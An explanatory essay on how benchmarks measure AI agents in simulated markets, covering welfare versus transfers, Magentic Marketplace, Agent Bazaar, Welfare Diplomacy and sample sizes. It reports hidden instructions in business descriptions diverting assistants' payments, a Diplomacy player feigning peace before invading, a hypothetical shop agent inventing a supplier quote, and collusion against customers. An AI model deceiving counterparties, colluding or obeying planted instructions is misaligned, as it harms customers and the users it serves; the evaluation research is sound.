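An agent that makes a hundred sales may have found a hundred new customers or none. To find out, researchers have to rerun the market with an older model or a simple program in the agent's place and keep everything else the same. Small differences in the set-up can cause large errors. In Zhu and Chang's first version, when the two rules applied, sellers used a different offer form and buyers chose differently. The rules seemed to raise welfare by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model. Once the form and the method of choosing were the same throughout, the estimates were 7.2, −13.9 and 23.8.

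A benchmark must count effort spent on rivalry as a cost. In a contest like Tullock's, recording only the winner's prize leaves out what all the contestants spent. For AI agents, these costs include computing, advertising and the time of any staff who check their work.

Firms run by copies of one model may do well together but badly against firms run by other models. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated five firms selling the same product for a year, with each customer comparing three prices. When the firms ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, they undercut one another until 87 percent of them went bankrupt. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 67 percent did, and with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, none did. These results don't show how a Sonnet firm would fare against Gemini rivals, a situation closer to what a real firm would face.

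The Gemini firms also show why a test has to run long enough. During the price war, customers could buy the product for less than it cost to supply. The surviving firm then charged about 3.4 times the cost, so a test that ended before then would have recorded only the low prices. A short test can also make a market look worse than it is. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, it took until the fourth round for almost all consumers to take part.

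### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) covers a whole purchase, from search to payment, and gives each customer an AI assistant agent and each business an AI service agent. The assistant searches a directory, sends questions to businesses, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Bansal and colleagues invented every customer and business, so they know exactly what each customer wants. One customer, for example, wants a plate of crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music.

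A customer's gain from a purchase is

V × F − P

where P is the price and V is what the customer's request is worth, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's main measure, consumer welfare, is the sum of these gains.

This measure leaves out the businesses, so it mixes value creation with transfers between businesses and customers. Suppose a meal costs 10 on average and is therefore worth 20 to the customer. If the assistant finds a suitable restaurant that charges 8 instead of 10, consumer welfare rises by 2, but restaurants receive 2 less. If it pays 10 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating, the customer loses 10 and, by the benchmark's definition, the meal produces nothing of value. To separate the two effects, the benchmark would also need to record what each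 order costs the business to supply.

One of the comparisons does provide evidence of value creation. Bansal and colleagues calculated what customers would gain if they always chose the cheapest business with the right menu, without knowing its amenities. The leading models did better than this, even when they had to search the directory themselves. Because the comparison already used the lowest price, the models must have done better by finding better matches or avoiding bad ones, rather than by paying less. When given the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

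When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, consumer welfare fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

Bansal and colleagues also tested five kinds of manipulation against an honest control. A business could claim false awards, invent customer reviews, warn of food poisoning at its rivals, or hide in its description one of two kinds of instruction to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the manipulator. The payments show how much business the manipulator won, but customers' losses depend on whether the manipulator could supply what they had asked for.

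The assistants' most consistent weakness was accepting the first proposal they received, which they did between 60 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then gain more from answering faster than from improving their offers. Much of the spending on speed would be rent-seeking, but the benchmark wouldn't measure it because fast replies cost nothing in the simulation. *PriceBench* (2026), a later test of booking agents, checks that a model isn't simply following the order of the options before inferring its preferences, because a model that always takes the first option gives no evidence of how it weighs price against quality.

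The market is also static. Agents do not learn from earlier purchases, so a business that deceives a customer loses no future trade. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether trust would have limited the deception.

Microsoft has since tested newer models in two-sided negotiations, though not in the full market. In its *SocialReasoning-Bench*, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash buy a product or schedule a meeting for a user. The main score for a purchase is the buyer's share of the surplus, much as on TERMS-Bench. Nearly every purchase went through, but the scores were at or close to zero. An agent can therefore create all the value available and still get almost the lowest possible score. In the scheduling task, the times that suit the user best suit the other person least, so a higher score again means one side gains at the other's expense.

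The score is still useful to someone choosing a loyal agent. Microsoft also compares each of the agent's steps with what a competent advocate would have done, to separate skill from luck. In about 90 percent of purchases, the three newer models negotiated diligently and still got a poor price. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) already uses both of the benchmark's tasks, among others, to train small models to hold out for better terms. Anyone who trains on such a score should also record how many worthwhile deals the agent loses by holding out.

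### Games in which everyone can gain

Researchers worked on some of these problems before language models could run a shop. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tested whether agents that had learned together could also deal with strangers. It used more than 80 scenarios, on matters such as sharing resources and returning favours, and found weaknesses that had not shown up in training. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes the method, in which the agents under test (the focal population) enter a familiar environment that also contains unfamiliar agents (the background population). *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes several of Melting Pot's creators, took up the same question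 for language models.

The board game Diplomacy shows how much the scoring rule matters. Seven players move armies around a map of Europe, and the first to hold 18 supply centres wins, so players can gain only at one another's expense. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, gave the game a fixed number of years and a new objective. Each winter, every player earns

points = supply centres held − military units

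and each tries to collect as many points as possible, however many the others have. The total now shows creation, transfer and destruction separately. Claiming a neutral centre adds a point a year to the total, capturing another player's centre moves a point from one player to the other, and keeping an army unit costs a point. Few other benchmarks charge so directly for the cost of rivalry.

In games between copies of the same model, GPT-4 did best, mainly because its players disarmed. Mukobi and colleagues then had one player act peacefully until the others had few units left, invade them, and disarm again in time to collect points. One such player was enough to exploit the rest. The language models kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it had attacked, a weakness that did not show up in games between copies.

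Mukobi and colleagues scored each group by a version of Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' points together. Two players with 6 points each get a product of 36, while players with 10 and 2 get 20, although both pairs total 12. The product can fall because points moved between players or because points were lost, so a benchmark must also report the sum to tell the two apart. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) reports the sum, the product and the smallest individual gain. The smallest gain shows whether a deal ignores someone's interests. The three measures often agree on which outcome is best, as they did in 90 percent of scenarios in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of simple games about AI risks.

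All three measures cover only the players. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways of sustaining cooperation between language models, warns that such cooperation can amount to collusion against others. Welfare Diplomacy has no one outside the seven players to harm, but collusion in a market can harm customers.

### Unwilling or unable?

A low total can mean that agents have the wrong goals or that they are bad at reaching them, and the remedies are different. Sourbut and colleagues proposed four measures, each running from 0 to 1, for games in which every principal has one agent:

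- Individual alignment is 1 if the agent ranks outcomes exactly as its principal does and 0 if it ranks them in the opposite order.
- Individual capability is how close the agent comes to its best possible reply to the others, on a scale from its worst reply to its best.
- Collective alignment is how close the agents' goals are to the shared goal of raising their total.
- Collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible total the agents manage to close by working together.

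In the earlier game between two sellers, the only equilibrium is for both to attack, which gives a total of 6. If both improve their products instead, the total is 12. If two agents always find their best reply when tested alone but average a total of 9 together, their collective capability is one half. Attacking is each seller's best reply whatever the other does, so a benchmark that reported only individual capability would reward capture, giving 1 to a seller that attacks and 0 to one that improves its product.

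Alignment is easier to estimate than capability. Researchers can estimate alignment by comparing an agent's score with its principal's gain in the outcomes they observe. To judge capability, they also need to know which better or worse outcomes the agent could have reached, and they may never observe those. Sourbut and colleagues therefore recommend observing agents both alone and together, since an agent that performs well alone may cooperate poorly.

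### What existing benchmarks record

The table compares the main tests of trade, negotiation and rivalry. "Truth" means information that lets researchers check what agents claim or achieve.

| Benchmark | Whose results it records | Truth it records | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TERMS-Bench | The agent's own share of the surplus | Both sides' price limits | One deal |
| SocialReasoning-Bench | The user's share of the surplus | Both sides' limits or preferences | One deal |
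| Zhu and Chang | Buyers and sellers | Buyers' values and sellers' costs | One deal |
| Magentic Marketplace | Customers, with payments to businesses | Whether each purchase meets the request | One purchase per request |
| Project Deal | Prices, number of deals, participants' ratings | Owners' stated price limits | One week |
| Toolflation | Sales of each tool and buyers' success | What each tool returns | Up to 19 rounds of rewriting |
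| TruthMarketTwin | Buyers and sellers | True quality | Ten rounds |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Each agent's bank balance | Payments, stock and prices | One simulated year |
| Agent Bazaar | Firms' profits, or car buyers' surplus | True quality of used cars | 365 days, or 50 rounds |
| Welfare Diplomacy | All seven players | The state of the board | Ten game years |

A benchmark can also lose information by averaging what it has recorded. Karten and colleagues combine four measures into one score: stable prices without bankruptcies, resistance to fraud, "welfare" and profit. "Welfare" here means the market's survival rate, and the score does not include customers' surplus. A cartel that kept prices high and steady would therefore do well on stability, "welfare" and profit.

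### A worked scorecard

Suppose a shop replaces the agent that runs it, and researchers simulate the same week with each agent. Unlike the old one, the new agent keeps popular goods in stock, invents a quote from a rival supplier to get a lower wholesale price, and spends 15 on advertisements that win customers from a competitor selling identical goods at the same price and cost. The table shows the change for each party, assuming the advertising firm breaks even.

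| Party | Fuller shelves | Invented quote | Advertisements | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop (principal) | +30 | +25 | +10 | +65 |
| Rival | −15 | 0 | −25 | −40 |
| Customers | +20 | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| Supplier | +10 | −25 | 0 | −15 |
| Total | +45 | 0 | −15 | +30 |
| Result | Creation | Transfer | Destruction | Creation |

The new agent raises profit by 65 and welfare by 30. An agent that only kept the shelves full would raise welfare by 45 but profit by 30, so a benchmark that ranks by profit would place it below the new agent. Each party's gain or loss matters too, because the new agent leaves the supplier and the rival worse off even though it creates value overall.

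Replacing the agent once fills in only the last column. To fill in the others, researchers have to repeat the week, blocking one behaviour at a time, for example by closing the advertising account. The separate effects may not add up exactly, because advertisements bring in more money when the shelves are full.

An experiment published in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) comes close to this design. Huang and Xiao simulated a car-rental market with 200 renters and six sellers, all played by language models. Half the renters received an assistant that could cancel an unwanted extra charge. They also ran each market without assistants, keeping the same renters and random events. Some renters had no assistant in either version.

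Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers could not change their prices or fees, and $8.70 when sellers could. About $5.00 of the $8.70 came from lower bills, which is mostly a transfer from the rental firms. The other $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and paid $120 for taxis. Supplying the car costs the firm $80, so this part is probably new value, though the study does not record what taxi firms lost.

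The outcome also depended on which model played the sellers. When Huang and Xiao changed only that model, the sellers charged no extra fees 87 percent of the time, up from about 19 percent.

### How many runs are enough?

A scorecard needs a margin of error. Suppose the total of +30 is an average over 16 pairs of runs, and the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 60. The 95 percent margin is about plus or minus 32, so the agent may have destroyed value. With 64 pairs, the margin falls to about 15, and the researchers could be fairly confident that the agent created value.

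Huang and Xiao's results for renters without assistants show how a small sample can mislead. In the first ten markets, these renters spent $1.71 a day more when other people had assistants, with a margin of $1.61, which looks like a small but real harm. In twenty further markets, they spent $0.28 less, with a margin of $1.14. Across all thirty, they spent $0.38 more, with a margin of $0.94, so there may have been no harm. Huang and Xiao also ran some markets twice without changing anything, and the two results typically differed by $2.60 through chance alone.

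Picking out striking cases makes the problem worse. Zhu and Chang took the four simulated buyers for whom the two rules had seemed to raise welfare most, by 229 on average, and ran each case three more times. The average fell to 37.6, with a plausible range of −34.2 to 109.3.

More runs cannot fix a test in which the agents don't act as their roles require. In a small check, Zhu and Chang told the seller to press harder for profit, and its average profit fell from 57.5 to 33.8. If a "self-interested" seller does not reliably pursue its own interest, the experiment provides little evidence about how a rule would restrain sellers that do. Zhu and Chang suggest two verdicts for such cases, neither of which means that the rule had no effect. A result is "invalid" if the design has a known flaw, such as different offer forms, and "inconclusive" if there are too few data or nobody has confirmed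 that the agents respond to their incentives.
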